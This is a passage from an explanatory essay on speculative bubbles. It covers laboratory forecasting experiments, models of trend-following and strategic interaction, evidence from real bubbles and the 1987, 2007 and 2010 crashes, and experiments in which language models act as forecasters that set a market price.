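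Everyone's forecasts can be correct during a bubble in this market. Suppose people expect the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 5 per cent per round. If they forecast 70.5 for tomorrow, today's price is 73.5/1.05 = 70. In the next round they forecast 71.025, and the price is 70.5, as they expected. Because their forecasts are accurate, they have no reason to change the rule, and the price moves away from 60 a little faster each round.

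The dividend can also pull high prices back down. *Machine Spirits*, which puts language models in this market, notes that a fixed dividend is a smaller return on a higher price. At 60, a dividend of 3 matches the 5 per cent that the safe investment pays. At 600, it returns only 0.5 per cent, so buyers must expect the price to rise by 4.5 per cent per round to do as well. If they stop expecting this, the price starts to fall, and people who follow trends then expect it to fall further.

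In these experiments, people only made forecasts, and the computer did the trading. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams had already found bubbles in 1988 in a market where people traded with each other. Participants bought and sold an asset that paid a random dividend at the end of each of 15 or 30 periods. Everyone knew the possible dividends and their probabilities, so anyone could work out the fundamental value by multiplying the average dividend by the number of periods left. With an average dividend of $0.24, the asset is worth $3.60 when 15 payments remain and $0.24 when one remains, so the price should fall steadily. In 14 of the 22 experiments, it rose well above the fundamental value and then crashed. Bubbles were less common, but still occurred, among experienced traders. Fehr and Tyran cite the study as evidence that competition among traders does not always correct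 their mistakes.

### Switching to the rule that has done best

People in the forecasting experiments did not know the price formula, so they had to learn from experience which rules worked. William Brock and Cars Hommes modelled this in 1997 by letting agents move to whichever forecasting rule has lately done best. Anufriev and colleagues apply a version of their model to the two markets of Heemeijer and colleagues. Their agents choose between two rules:

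- Adaptive rule: next forecast = 0.75 × last price + 0.25 × last forecast
- Trend rule: next forecast = last price + the last price change

After each round, a rule's score becomes a tenth of its previous score, minus its squared error in that round. Ten per cent of agents keep their current rule. The others divide themselves between the rules in proportion to exp(1.5 × score), so most of them choose the better one. Suppose half the agents use each rule, and in the first round the trend rule is exactly right while the adaptive rule misses by 1. The weights are then 1 and exp(−1.5) = 0.22, so 82 per cent of the agents who reconsider pick the trend rule, and its share of all agents rises from 50 to 79 per cent.

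Under positive feedback, trend followers create the trends that they forecast, which improves their score and attracts more agents to the trend rule. When the price eventually turns, the rule's forecast is far off and some agents drop it, but they return as the price moves the other way. Under negative feedback, trend followers make the price jump from one side of 60 to the other, which makes their forecasts wrong. Almost all agents abandon the trend rule within a few rounds, and the price settles.

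The trend rule never disappears under negative feedback. Once the price is steady, both rules give the same forecast, so agents have no reason to prefer one. Some drift back to the trend rule and disturb the price slightly, and others then leave it again. In the simulation, the price ends up cycling between 59.74 and 60.26, with about 19 per cent of agents using the trend rule.

In both the model and the experiment, the price under positive feedback also swings more if it starts further from 60. But Anufriev and colleagues chose the rules after seeing which ones suited each market, and set the switching speeds partly by trial and error. Their simulations show that switching between two simple rules is enough to produce both results, though other ways of learning might produce them too.

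### When a few mistaken people matter

In the markets described so far, everyone learns in much the same way. In the 1980s, John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman studied what happens when some people are naive and the rest anticipate what the naive ones will do. They found that naive people have a large effect on the outcome if actions are strategic complements and a small effect if they are strategic substitutes.

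A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the right action has changed, and the old one is now 10 too high. Naive people carry on as before. Sophisticated people know how many naive people there are and choose the action that suits them best given the average. With complements, their best deviation from the right action is 0.9 times the average deviation, and with substitutes it is −0.9 times the average. If a fraction *n* are naive, the average deviation is 10*n*/(1 − 0.9(1 − *n*)) with complements and 10*n*/(1 + 0.9(1 − *n*)) with substitutes:

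| Share of naive people | Complements | No interaction | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 7.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 75% | 9.7 | 7.5 | 6.1 |

With complements, one naive person in ten keeps the average action more than halfway to the old one, because the other nine, who understand the situation perfectly, do best by partly copying the naive person.

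In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2007; final version published in 2008), Fehr and Tyran describe an experiment with 76 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, every student chose a price between 1 and 30 and forecast the average price of the other three. In ten groups, students earned more by charging more when the others charged more (complements). In the other nine, they earned more by charging less when the others charged more (substitutes). Fehr and Tyran designed the payoffs so that a forecasting error of a given size reduced earnings by the same amount in both versions.

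After round 15, the experimenters halved the amount of money in the game. They announced this in advance and gave everyone new payoff tables. The average price in equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing their own price, fell from 25 to 12.5. Real earnings in equilibrium stayed the same, so players could all have moved to the new prices at once if they had expected each other to adjust.

| After the change | Complements | Substitutes |
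|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first round, compared with equilibrium | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
| Average expectation in the first round, compared with equilibrium | 8.0 above | 0.9 above |
| Students choosing exactly the equilibrium price in the first two rounds | 23% | 67% |
| Rounds in which the average price differed significantly from equilibrium | first 8 | none |

In both versions, students chose prices close to the best response to the prices they expected from the others. The delay under complements therefore occurred because they correctly expected the others to keep prices high.

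Part of the delay came from money illusion, the confusion of sums of money with what they can buy. Participants had to divide the amounts in the payoff tables by the average price to find their real earnings, so high prices looked more profitable than they were. When Fehr and Tyran gave other groups tables of real earnings, prices under complements were significantly too high for four rounds instead of eight. They attribute the remaining delay to anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a familiar starting point. Neither problem had much effect under substitutes.

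Haltiwanger and Waldman's mechanism explains part of this difference. Fehr and Tyran simulated groups in which three players expect the last average price to continue and the fourth anticipates what they will do. These groups take 11 rounds to adjust under complements and 2 under substitutes. If all four players expect the last price to continue, adjustment takes 12 rounds in both cases, so the type of incentive affects the speed only when at least one player looks ahead.

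But no single mix of players fits both sets of results. The substitutes groups behaved as if one player in four was naive, while the complements groups behaved as if all four were after the first round. Fehr and Tyran conclude that the incentives also affected how people thought. After the change, 49 per cent of students had rational expectations under substitutes, compared with 26 per cent under complements. They attribute this to the much larger errors that naive expectations cause under substitutes. In one case with three naive players, a naive player misjudges the others' average price by 17 under substitutes but by only 2 under complements.

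Groups of four or six are much smaller than real markets. *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of whether the result depends on group size, with more than 1,000 participants in groups of 2 to 16. Each person chose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to a target won a prize. The target was 20 plus two-thirds of the others' average in one version (complements) and 100 minus two-thirds of it in the other (substitutes), so the equilibrium was 60 in both. In groups of five or more, people strayed further from 60 under complements than under substitutes, but there was no clear difference in smaller groups. Participants got no feedback from earlier rounds, so the effect does not depend on learning from past prices.

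Liu (2016), in *Heterogeneity in Guessing Games*, varied the mix of informed and uninformed players by telling some of them the theoretical solution. As Haltiwanger and Waldman predicted, the uninformed players had an effect out of proportion to their number when guesses were strategic complements, meaning that a player's best guess rose with the guesses of others.

In Fehr and Tyran's experiment, the same people faced a single change and then had 15 rounds to adjust. Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2017), in *Limited rationality and the strategic environment*, made a number-guessing game more realistic by repeatedly changing the payoffs and replacing some players with inexperienced ones. Both complications can slow the approach to equilibrium considerably, and perhaps prevent the group from ever reaching it. In a follow-up of the same name, Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2021) used Fehr and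 Tyran's pricing game with complements. Players did not adjust immediately even when the same change was repeated, but they recovered from later changes faster than players in the number-guessing game had. Newcomers slowed adjustment in the pricing game too.

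## What do real bubbles and crashes show about who amplifies?

In a laboratory market, the experimenter knows that the share is worth 60, but nobody knew what an internet company was worth in March 2000. Economists who study real markets therefore look at what investors say they expect, which shares they hold, and who traded with whom when prices collapsed.

### Do investors expect rises to continue?

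*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six American surveys conducted between 1963 and 2011. The respondents included individual investors, finance directors of large companies and writers of investment newsletters. Most of the surveys moved together, with an average correlation of 0.43. Optimism generally rose after share prices had risen. When prices had gone up by 20 per cent over the past year, individual investors polled by Gallup expected returns about 1.8 percentage points higher over the next year. Their expected return peaked at 14.3 per cent in January 2000, two months before technology shares peaked. It was lowest, at 3.9 per cent, in February 2009, a month before the market began to recover from the financial crisis.

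In all six surveys, higher expectations preceded lower returns over the following year, though the relationship was statistically clear in only two of them.

Greenwood and Shleifer also estimated how far back investors look, which matters greatly in Arnold and Brunner's version of the speculation model. On average across the surveys, each quarter's return had 0.56 times the influence of the next, more recent one, so the last four quarters made up about 90 per cent of the total influence. Gallup's respondents looked further back, with a factor of 0.77. Investors like these could overreact, as in De Long and colleagues' model, to a price rise caused by speculators buying a few months earlier, but a price jump several years earlier would hardly affect them.

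Some economists distrust survey evidence. John Cochrane, for example, objects that answers depend on how people interpret the questions. Greenwood and Shleifer reply that the questions refer plainly to stock market returns, and that people act on their answers. The correlation between Gallup's measure of optimism and the flow of money into share funds was 0.69.

People who extrapolate do not necessarily destabilise a price, because others may push it back harder. *Comparing Behavioural Heterogeneity Across Asset Classes* (Ter Ellen, Hommes and Zwinkels, 2017) estimates both forces for seven price series, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2015. Its model, which resembles the one Hommes fitted to the US stock market, has investors switch between two rules for predicting the gap between price and fundamental value. The second and third columns give the expected gap as a multiple of the previous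 gap. The final two columns follow from these estimates.

| Price | Trend followers | Fundamentalists | Loop gain with half of each | Share of trend followers that brings the gain to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar against yen | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.82 | none |
| Dollar against pound | 1.19 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 69% |
| Gold | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.78 | none |
| Oil | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.71 | none |
| US consumer prices | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 56% |
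| US house prices | 1.41 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 45% |

In the markets for yen, gold and oil, even the trend followers expected the gap to close, but more slowly than the fundamentalists did. House prices were the least stable. At times so many people followed the trend that the gain reached about 1.3, meaning that people in the market, on average, expected the gap to grow by 30 per cent in a quarter.

For these estimates, ter Ellen and colleagues took fundamental value to be the average price over the previous five years, so that they could treat all seven series alike. This choice is awkward because a steadily rising price is above its past average whether or not it is too high. US consumer prices were above theirs in every quarter of the sample because of inflation. Ter Ellen and colleagues report that their main results hold with other measures of value. But they found no significant difference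 between the two groups for US shares, whereas Hommes, who valued shares by their dividends, did.

### What skilled investors did

If extrapolators push a price too high, informed investors have a reason to sell. But Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2013), in *X-CAPM*, calculate that rational investors would sell only a little, even if they understood the extrapolators perfectly. After a rise, extrapolators will keep buying for a while, so returns in the near future will not be especially low even though the price is too high. When half the investors are of each kind and extrapolation is as strong as in the surveys, yearly price changes vary 30 per cent more than in a fully rational market.

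The rational investors in that model still trade against the bubble. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined whether real ones did, using the quarterly holdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to the US regulator between 1998 and 2000. For each quarter, they selected the 20% of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. This group, mostly internet and other technology companies, quadrupled in value in about two years and then lost more than half of its gains by the end of 2000.

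When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, the hedge funds had 31 per cent of their share portfolios in this group of technology shares, compared with 21 per cent for the market as a whole. They had bought most heavily in the third quarter of 1999, raising the proportion from 16 to 29 per cent just before prices almost doubled. The regulator's forms do not list short positions, so the funds could have been betting against technology shares elsewhere. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked this by comparing the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares. Most kinds of fund gained when technology shares beat the market. Funds that specialised in short selling were the exception, and even they began betting heavily against technology shares only after July 1999.

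The hedge funds seem to have timed their trades skilfully. Their stake in a typical technology company was largest one quarter before its share price peaked, and they had sold about 25 per cent of that stake by the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio copying their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5 per cent per quarter. The data cover only 12 quarters, so this might partly be luck, but the same funds showed no such skill with other shares.

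The experiences of two well-known managers show why a fund might go along with a bubble. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares, and in the last quarter of 1999 clients withdrew about 25 per cent of the money in one of his main funds. In March 2000, just as technology shares started to fall, he announced that the fund would close. Soros Fund Management had predicted the end of the boom too early, in spring 1999. During the third quarter it raised its technology holdings from less than 20 per cent to about 60 per cent of its share portfolio, and new money flowed in. It lost money and clients in the crash but survived.

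The managers in the sample owned only about 0.3 per cent of all US shares, so Brunnermeier and Nagel do not claim that they moved prices. Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu (2011) studied a wider set of investors and found that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. Hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers, but mutual funds and investment advisers put in the most money. Institutions then sold heavily in March 2000, while individuals bought even faster than before. These findings largely contradict the popular view that amateurs inflated this bubble while professionals resisted it.

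Why the professionals bought is less clear. They may have been buying ahead of trend followers, as in De Long and colleagues' second model. Or they may have expected other informed investors to keep holding. Dilip Abreu and Brunnermeier argue that a bubble bursts only when enough informed investors sell at about the same time, so an investor who expects the others to wait does best by waiting too. Both explanations predict that skilled investors will buy overpriced shares and profit from them, so the data on holdings cannot show which one applies.

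In a much older case, in London in 1720, South Sea Company stock rose from under £130 in January to more than £900 in the summer and then collapsed. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) studies the daily trades of Hoare's, a young bank in the West End. Temin and Voth argue that the bank knew the stock was overpriced and bought it anyway, making a profit of about £28,000. They find that the usual reasons for not trading against a bubble, restrictions on short selling and agency problems (conflicts of interest that arise when people manage money for others), did not hold the bank back. In their view, it rode the bubble because it could predict other investors' enthusiasm, and such an investor may trade against a bubble only when some event leads others to do so too.

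An investor who sees that a price is too high can still lose money. Isaac Newton also decided early that the South Sea boom would end badly, and sold his stock at a large profit. *Isaac Newton and the perils of the financial South Sea* (Odlyzko, 2020) recounts that he then changed his mind, bought back in near the top and lost much of his fortune. An article in *Financial History* (2018) puts the price of his first new purchases at about double his selling price. While the price was rising, Newton's purchases added to demand just as the bank's did.

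Other informed investors do sell, but once they have sold out they have no further effect on the price. *Extrapolation and Bubbles* (Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2016) explains such episodes with a model in which nobody can sell short. A run of good news raises the price, and extrapolators buy from fundamentalists. Once the fundamentalists have sold all their shares, they cannot sell into further rises, and the extrapolators trade only with each other. The market thus loses its main stabilising force when the price is furthest from fundamental value. The fundamentalists return only after the price has fallen a long way.

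### Can anyone recognise a bubble in advance?

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that the word "bubble" describes anything real. In his 2013 Nobel lecture, he defined a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and said that research had found no reliable evidence that stock market falls are ever predictable. The earlier price looks foolish after a crash, but it was a bubble by his definition only if someone could have predicted the fall at the time. People who warn of bubbles also tend to forget the rises that continued.

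In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You searched US data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose share prices had risen by more than 100 per cent in two years, both in total and relative to the market. They found 40 cases. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40 per cent at some point in the next two years.

Fama is right that average returns were not unusually low after these rises, since the booms that continued made up for the ones that crashed. But the risk of a crash was much higher than normal, and it grew with the size of the rise. It was about 20 per cent after a rise of 50 per cent relative to the market, 53 per cent after a rise of 100 per cent and 80 per cent after a rise of 150 per cent. Industries in other countries crashed about as often after similar rises. The booms that crashed also tended to have more volatile prices, more new shares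 on sale and faster recent growth, and to favour younger companies, but forty cases is a small sample for testing so many characteristics.

Even a correct warning would have been hard to trade on. In the booms that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30 per cent on average between the date the boom first met the definition and the peak. A fund that sold short on that date would have lost nearly a third of its bet before prices fell, and its clients might have left by then, as Robertson's did.

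Fama's objection also applies to the hedge fund evidence. Brunnermeier and Nagel assume that technology shares were overpriced. If the shares were not, the funds were simply good investors in a risky industry. The assumption seems reasonable, since prices at the peak implied that several hundred internet companies would on average grow faster than some of the fastest-growing companies in history. The evidence from the three crashes below depends less on this assumption, because most of the selling followed known rules, and in two of the crashes prices recovered within days or minutes.

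### October 1987

Portfolio insurance is the clearest historical case of a widely used positive-feedback strategy. Pension funds hired firms to run the programs, which sold either shares or index futures. An index future is a contract whose value follows a whole group of shares, so selling one quickly reduces exposure to all of them. The Brady Commission, which investigated the 1987 crash for the US president, reported that these programs covered $60 to $90 billion of shares and called for selling about 20 per cent of them after a 10 per cent fall in the market.

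An investor who keeps her savings half in shares and half in bonds does the opposite on a smaller scale. If she has $100 in each and shares fall by 10 per cent, she buys $5 more of shares, whereas an insured fund with $100 in shares sells $20. It would take four investors like her to absorb that fund's sales.

Share prices fell by about 10 per cent between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, after bad news on US trade and a proposal in Congress to tax takeovers. The insurance programs should by then have sold at least $12 billion, but had managed less than $4 billion. On Monday 19 October, they therefore started the day with a large backlog, and the loop ran as follows:

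1. The programs sold index futures in Chicago, pushing them below the value of the shares in the index.
2. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such differences, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares in New York.
3. Share prices fell, so the programs had to sell more futures.

Other institutions anticipated the insurers' sales and sold first, just as speculators buy ahead of trend followers. Later in the day, the New York exchange's order system was so overloaded that arbitrage became difficult. Futures fell far below share prices, which frightened other investors, and some insurers sold shares directly. The insurers sold about $4 billion in futures and $2 billion in shares that day. The Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

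Several events on Tuesday could have stopped the loop, though nobody can say how much each contributed. The Federal Reserve promised to supply banks with money, the Chicago exchange suspended trading in the main index future for less than an hour, and large companies announced they would buy back their own shares. The Dow rose by almost 6 per cent that day, even though the insurers were still selling.

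Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the October 1987 crash. Richard Roll pointed out that all 23 national markets he examined fell that month, 19 of them by more than 20 per cent, and that the US fall was among the smallest in local currency. Few of the other countries had much portfolio insurance. Robert Shiller, who sent questionnaires to investors within days, found that most had reacted to the falling prices and could not name any particular news. This suggests that many people were following the same rule as portfolio insurance, selling when prices fell, without using a computer.

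Hayne Leland, a co-inventor of portfolio insurance, and Gerard Gennotte suggested how fairly small sales could have had a large effect. The insurers sold because their rule required it, and knew nothing bad about the companies. But other investors couldn't tell who was selling or why. If they took the sales as a sign that someone had bad news, they would lower their estimates of what shares were worth and not step in to buy. In that case, an insurer that announced its sales in advance would do much less damage.

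### August 2007

The quantitative hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 were mostly using rules that steady prices. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* by simulating a simple rule of this kind. The rule buys shares each day that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. This negative-feedback strategy makes money when the previous day's price movements were exaggerated.

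As more funds adopted such strategies, profits shrank. The simulated rule earned about 1.4 per cent a day in 1995 but about 0.1 per cent a day in 2007. Funds borrowed more to keep up their returns, and borrowing changed how they responded to losses.

Suppose a fund with $100 of its own money owns $400 of shares and has sold another $400 short, a total of eight times its capital. If the shares it owns fall by 2 per cent and those it has sold short rise by 2 per cent, it loses $16. Its remaining $84 supports positions of only $672 at the same ratio, so it has to close $128 of them by selling the shares that have just fallen and buying back those that have just risen. Other funds with similar positions then lose money and have to do the same. So a strategy that normally pushes against price movements can reinforce them when its users have borrowed heavily.

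Khandani and Lo think the loop started when at least one large fund quickly sold a portfolio of this type, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. From 7 to 9 August, their simulated rule lost almost 7 per cent without borrowing, which would have been disastrous for a fund with heavy debts. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed, because the funds were selling some shares and buying others. The S&P 500 index of large US companies even rose on the first two of those days.

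On Friday 10 August, the rule regained nearly 6 per cent. Khandani and Lo take the rebound as a sign that forced trading had caused the losses, since bad news about the companies would have lowered prices for longer. The losses most likely stopped because the forced sellers had finished and others bought at the distorted prices. The following Monday, Goldman Sachs announced that it and other investors were putting $3 billion into one of its funds. Funds that had kept their positions recovered much of their loss, while those that had cut them on Thursday did not.

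This account is a hypothesis based on simulated returns, because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' actual trades. Their later work with share transaction records gave it some support but changed the timing. They found signs that funds had been closing such positions since July, and that traders who normally buy and sell at short notice withdrew starting on 8 August. If so, the losses came from similar funds selling while other traders stopped absorbing the sales.

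### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report on the crash that September. Traders had already been nervous that day about the Greek debt crisis, and offers to buy the main index future, the E-mini, had dropped to less than half their morning level.

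At 2.32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or speed. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long, were among the first buyers. They bought about 3,300 contracts net, then began selling them, mostly to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

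This loop ran through the volume of trading. If each contract that the program sells leads to *k* further trades in the next minute, the program responds by selling 0.09 × (1 + *k*) contracts. By this rough calculation, the loop becomes unstable when that number exceeds one, which happens if traders pass each contract on more than about ten times. In the worst 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

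As prices fell, other firms' systems paused automatically, and the remaining offers to buy E-minis shrank to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2.45 p.m. the Chicago exchange's computers halted E-mini trading for five seconds. When it resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The disruption continued for several more minutes in individual shares, where many traders had withdrawn. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

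The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, while the price was rising. The program was selling even faster under the same rule, but the price still recovered once there were enough buyers. This suggests that the shortage of buyers mattered at least as much as the program.

In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun reached a similar conclusion about high-frequency traders. Using records that identified every account trading the E-mini, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders. These 16 behaved much as they had on the previous days. They did not start the crash, but they made it worse by competing with slower traders for the few remaining offers to buy. Their normal behaviour was harmful only when nobody was willing to hold the contracts for longer.

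The Chicago exchange objected to the regulators' emphasis on a single seller, saying that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up only a small part of the trading. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with helping to cause the crash. His software had placed large orders to sell E-minis and moved or cancelled them before anyone could accept, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but he had switched the software off at about 2.40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall.

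## Do language models create bubbles when their forecasts set the price?

The programs that sold in the 1987 and 2010 crashes followed rules their owners had written. Nobody writes a rule for how a language model responds to a rising price, so researchers have to test it. One way is to put models into the laboratory markets that economists built for people, where a computer sets the price from the average forecast and the right price is 60.

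### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* reports an early test, run in March and April 2024, of two OpenAI models that are now outdated, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six copies of one model forecast the next price in each of 50 rounds, and the price formulas came from Heemeijer and colleagues. The copies' instructions, almost the same as those given to the students in Amsterdam, described in words how forecasts affected the price but did not give the formula.

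Under negative feedback, the price settled near 60 with both models. This took 10 to 15 rounds with GPT-4, not much longer than with people, and about 25 with GPT-3.5. The copies mostly repeated the last price as their forecast, so the swings around 60 died out slowly. In some GPT-3.5 markets, the swings grew for a while before shrinking.

Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow price swings and never settled. GPT-4 settled quickly at a price slightly above 60, as some groups of people had. Like people, both models followed trends in this market but not in the other one. On average, people expected about two-thirds of the last price change to repeat. GPT-4 was close to this figure and GPT-3.5 was above it.

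In one of the GPT-3.5 markets, a rise ended without any copy judging the price too high. In round 36, the price was still climbing and the copies were forecasting further rises. In round 39, one copy lowered its forecast by 2.5, which took about 0.4 off the price and stopped the climb. Its written explanation was that the upward trend would continue. The researchers attributed the mismatch to random variation in the model's output. Over the next few rounds the other copies lowered their forecasts too, and the price fell until the experiment ended.

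The results depended heavily on a setting called memory, which controlled how many of its own earlier answers, including the reasoning, each copy could see. Every copy always saw all past prices and its own past forecasts, but GPT-4 still failed to converge in either kind of market when it could see only its latest answer. It converged in both when it could see three or more. Temperature mattered less. Whoever builds the software around a model chooses its memory, so the same model could steady a price in one company's product and fail to do so in another's.

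The copies also behaved more alike than people did. Under positive feedback, people fell into two clusters. One group started from the last price and added the trend, while the other also gave weight to their own previous forecasts. The models had no separate cluster that used only the last price and the trend, and under negative feedback nearly every copy used the same simple rule. Copies that share a rule also share its errors, so averaging six forecasts cannot remove them.

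### A market that can run away

Neither model produced anything like the bubbles of the 2008 experiment with people, partly because the markets differed. In the 2024 tests, the models forecast the next price, whereas people in the 2008 market had to forecast two rounds ahead, which makes trend following far more destabilising.

Suppose the price in two markets has just moved from 60 to 61. Forecasts affect the price equally strongly in both, and all forecasters expect the latest change to repeat in each coming round. In the first market, they forecast one round ahead, so they add one change to the last price. The price peaks just below 64 and then swings back. In the second, they forecast two rounds ahead, so they add two changes. The next prices are 62.9, 66.3, 72.4 and 83.6, and the price reaches 915 ten rounds after it was 61.

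*Machine Spirits*, published in April 2026, tested 15 models in the 2008 market. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the research institute Ai2, and ranged from small ones that anyone can download to large commercial ones. Each market again had six copies of one model and lasted 50 rounds, and each model played in 6 to 20 markets. The copies knew the average dividend and the interest rate, so they could work out the fundamental value. Each could earn up to 1,300 points per round for accuracy. Forecasts were still capped at 1,000, but the copies learned of the cap only when they hit it.

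The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds. They called a forecaster biased if its forecasts were off in a systematic way, for example if the price regularly came out lower whenever the forecast was high. These are the results for ten of the models and for the people in the 2008 experiment:

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Biased forecasters |
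|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| People | 83% | 204 | 790 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 76 | 95 | 100% |
| OLMO-Instruct | 0% | 68 | 77 | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 60 | 66 | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 | 0% |

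Only the first five models in the table produced bubbles. Seven others, including GPT-4o Mini, OLMO-Instruct and GPT-4.1, never did, but at least 79 per cent of their copies were biased. With GPT-4.1, for instance, the price was right on average but wavered around 60. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, forecast 60, or very close to it, almost all the time.

OLMO-Think's average peak of 954 is almost the highest price the limit on forecasts allows, so its bubbles, like the largest human ones, probably stopped growing only because they reached that limit. The models' bubbles also had a different shape from the human ones. With people, the price took about 16 rounds to peak and then about 3 to halve. With Qwen3-14B, it took about 7 rounds to peak and about 9 to halve. With o3-mini, it took almost 14 rounds to halve.

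*Machine Spirits* concludes that most of o3's six bubbles were not speculative, because a statistical test found growth clearly faster than 5 per cent per round, the rate that accurate forecasts can sustain, in only one of them. This conclusion is harder to accept, because o3's prices rose from about 60 to a peak above 300 in only about eight rounds, and growth of 5 per cent would take far longer. The test probably had too few rounds to detect the faster growth.

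According to *Machine Spirits*, earlier studies by Henning and colleagues and by Muntoni found in 2025 that models were less prone to bubbles than people, and an earlier study by Wang and colleagues found that newer reasoning models forecast the fundamental value. All of these behaviours appear among the 15 models, so one model's result is a poor guide to how another will behave. Qwen3-32B even behaved differently from one market to another.

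### Which models make bubbles

The researchers looked for an explanation in two properties of each model: its capability and how boldly it extrapolates. They measured capability by averaging the model's scores on three tests of mathematics, science and programming. To measure extrapolation, they showed every model the same six prices, which rise from 53.65 to 67.47 in growing steps, and asked for the price two rounds later. A forecaster who repeats the last step twice would answer 75.4. One who expects the steps to keep growing would give a higher number, and one who trusts the fundamental value would answer 60.

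Bubbles came from models of middling capability that extrapolated aggressively. Weak models that extrapolated cautiously produced biased forecasts but no bubbles. The most capable models generally forecast 60 in the market, which was the share's actual value, whether or not they had extrapolated aggressively in the test. Fitting an accelerating curve to a list of prices takes some skill, but it takes a different kind of insight to divide the dividend by the interest rate and see that a price of 900 is far too high.

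With only 15 models, this pattern could easily have other causes. An experiment with Qwen3-14B is more convincing, because users can switch off the reasoning that this model writes out before answering. It produced a bubble in all 20 markets with reasoning and in none of 40 without it. The researchers then left the reasoning off and asked the model to pay attention to accelerating trends, for example by fitting an exponential curve. Bubbles appeared in 52 per cent of another 40 markets. That prompt also told the model to take its time and think step by step, so the curve fitting may not explain the whole increase. Still, the comparison shows that extra reasoning can make a model more likely to create bubbles, at least when the reasoning doesn't consider what the share is worth.

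The models' written explanations are consistent with this. In markets with bubbles, many explanations relied on percentage growth or accelerating trends, and few mentioned a fundamental value. GPT-4.1 was an exception: it often described such trends but moderated its forecasts, and the price never rose sharply. The switching experiment is better evidence than the explanations, because a model's explanations do not always match its forecasts, and GPT-3.5's did not.

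Models extrapolate outside this artificial market too. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, asked models to predict the short-term returns of real shares. Recent movements in individual shares tend to reverse, but the models expected them to continue, and this bias was hard to remove by changing the prompt. The models were also more pessimistic when they saw the same history as prices instead of returns. The forecasts did not affect any prices, so the study is evidence about how models forecast, but not about what happens when their forecasts set the price.

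Some of the models had probably read about the 2008 experiment during training. When the researchers showed them the instructions and asked for the source, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash named the paper, and Gemini-2.5-Flash could describe the main result. These five include all three models that forecast the fundamental price, so it is hard to tell whether capability or familiarity with the experiment explains their forecasts. However, a model that repeated what it had read would have produced bubbles, which the paper is known for. o3 and GPT-4.1 also knew the paper as well as those three did, but did not settle at 60. None of the models knew that prices had come close to 1,000, and most guessed a peak between 100 and 300.

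### Six different models in one market

A real market would contain a mixture of models. The researchers therefore built a market with six different ones, two from each group:

- Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, which always produced bubbles on their own
- R1-Llama and Gemma, which were biased but never produced bubbles
- GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, which forecast 60 or close to it

They ran this market 50 times, and about half the runs had a bubble:

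| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| No bubble, price steady throughout | 30% |
| No bubble, but noticeable swings | 18% |
| Bubble with the large swings in the first 25 rounds | 30% |
| Bubble with the large swings in the last 25 rounds | 12% |
| Bubble with large swings in both halves | 10% |

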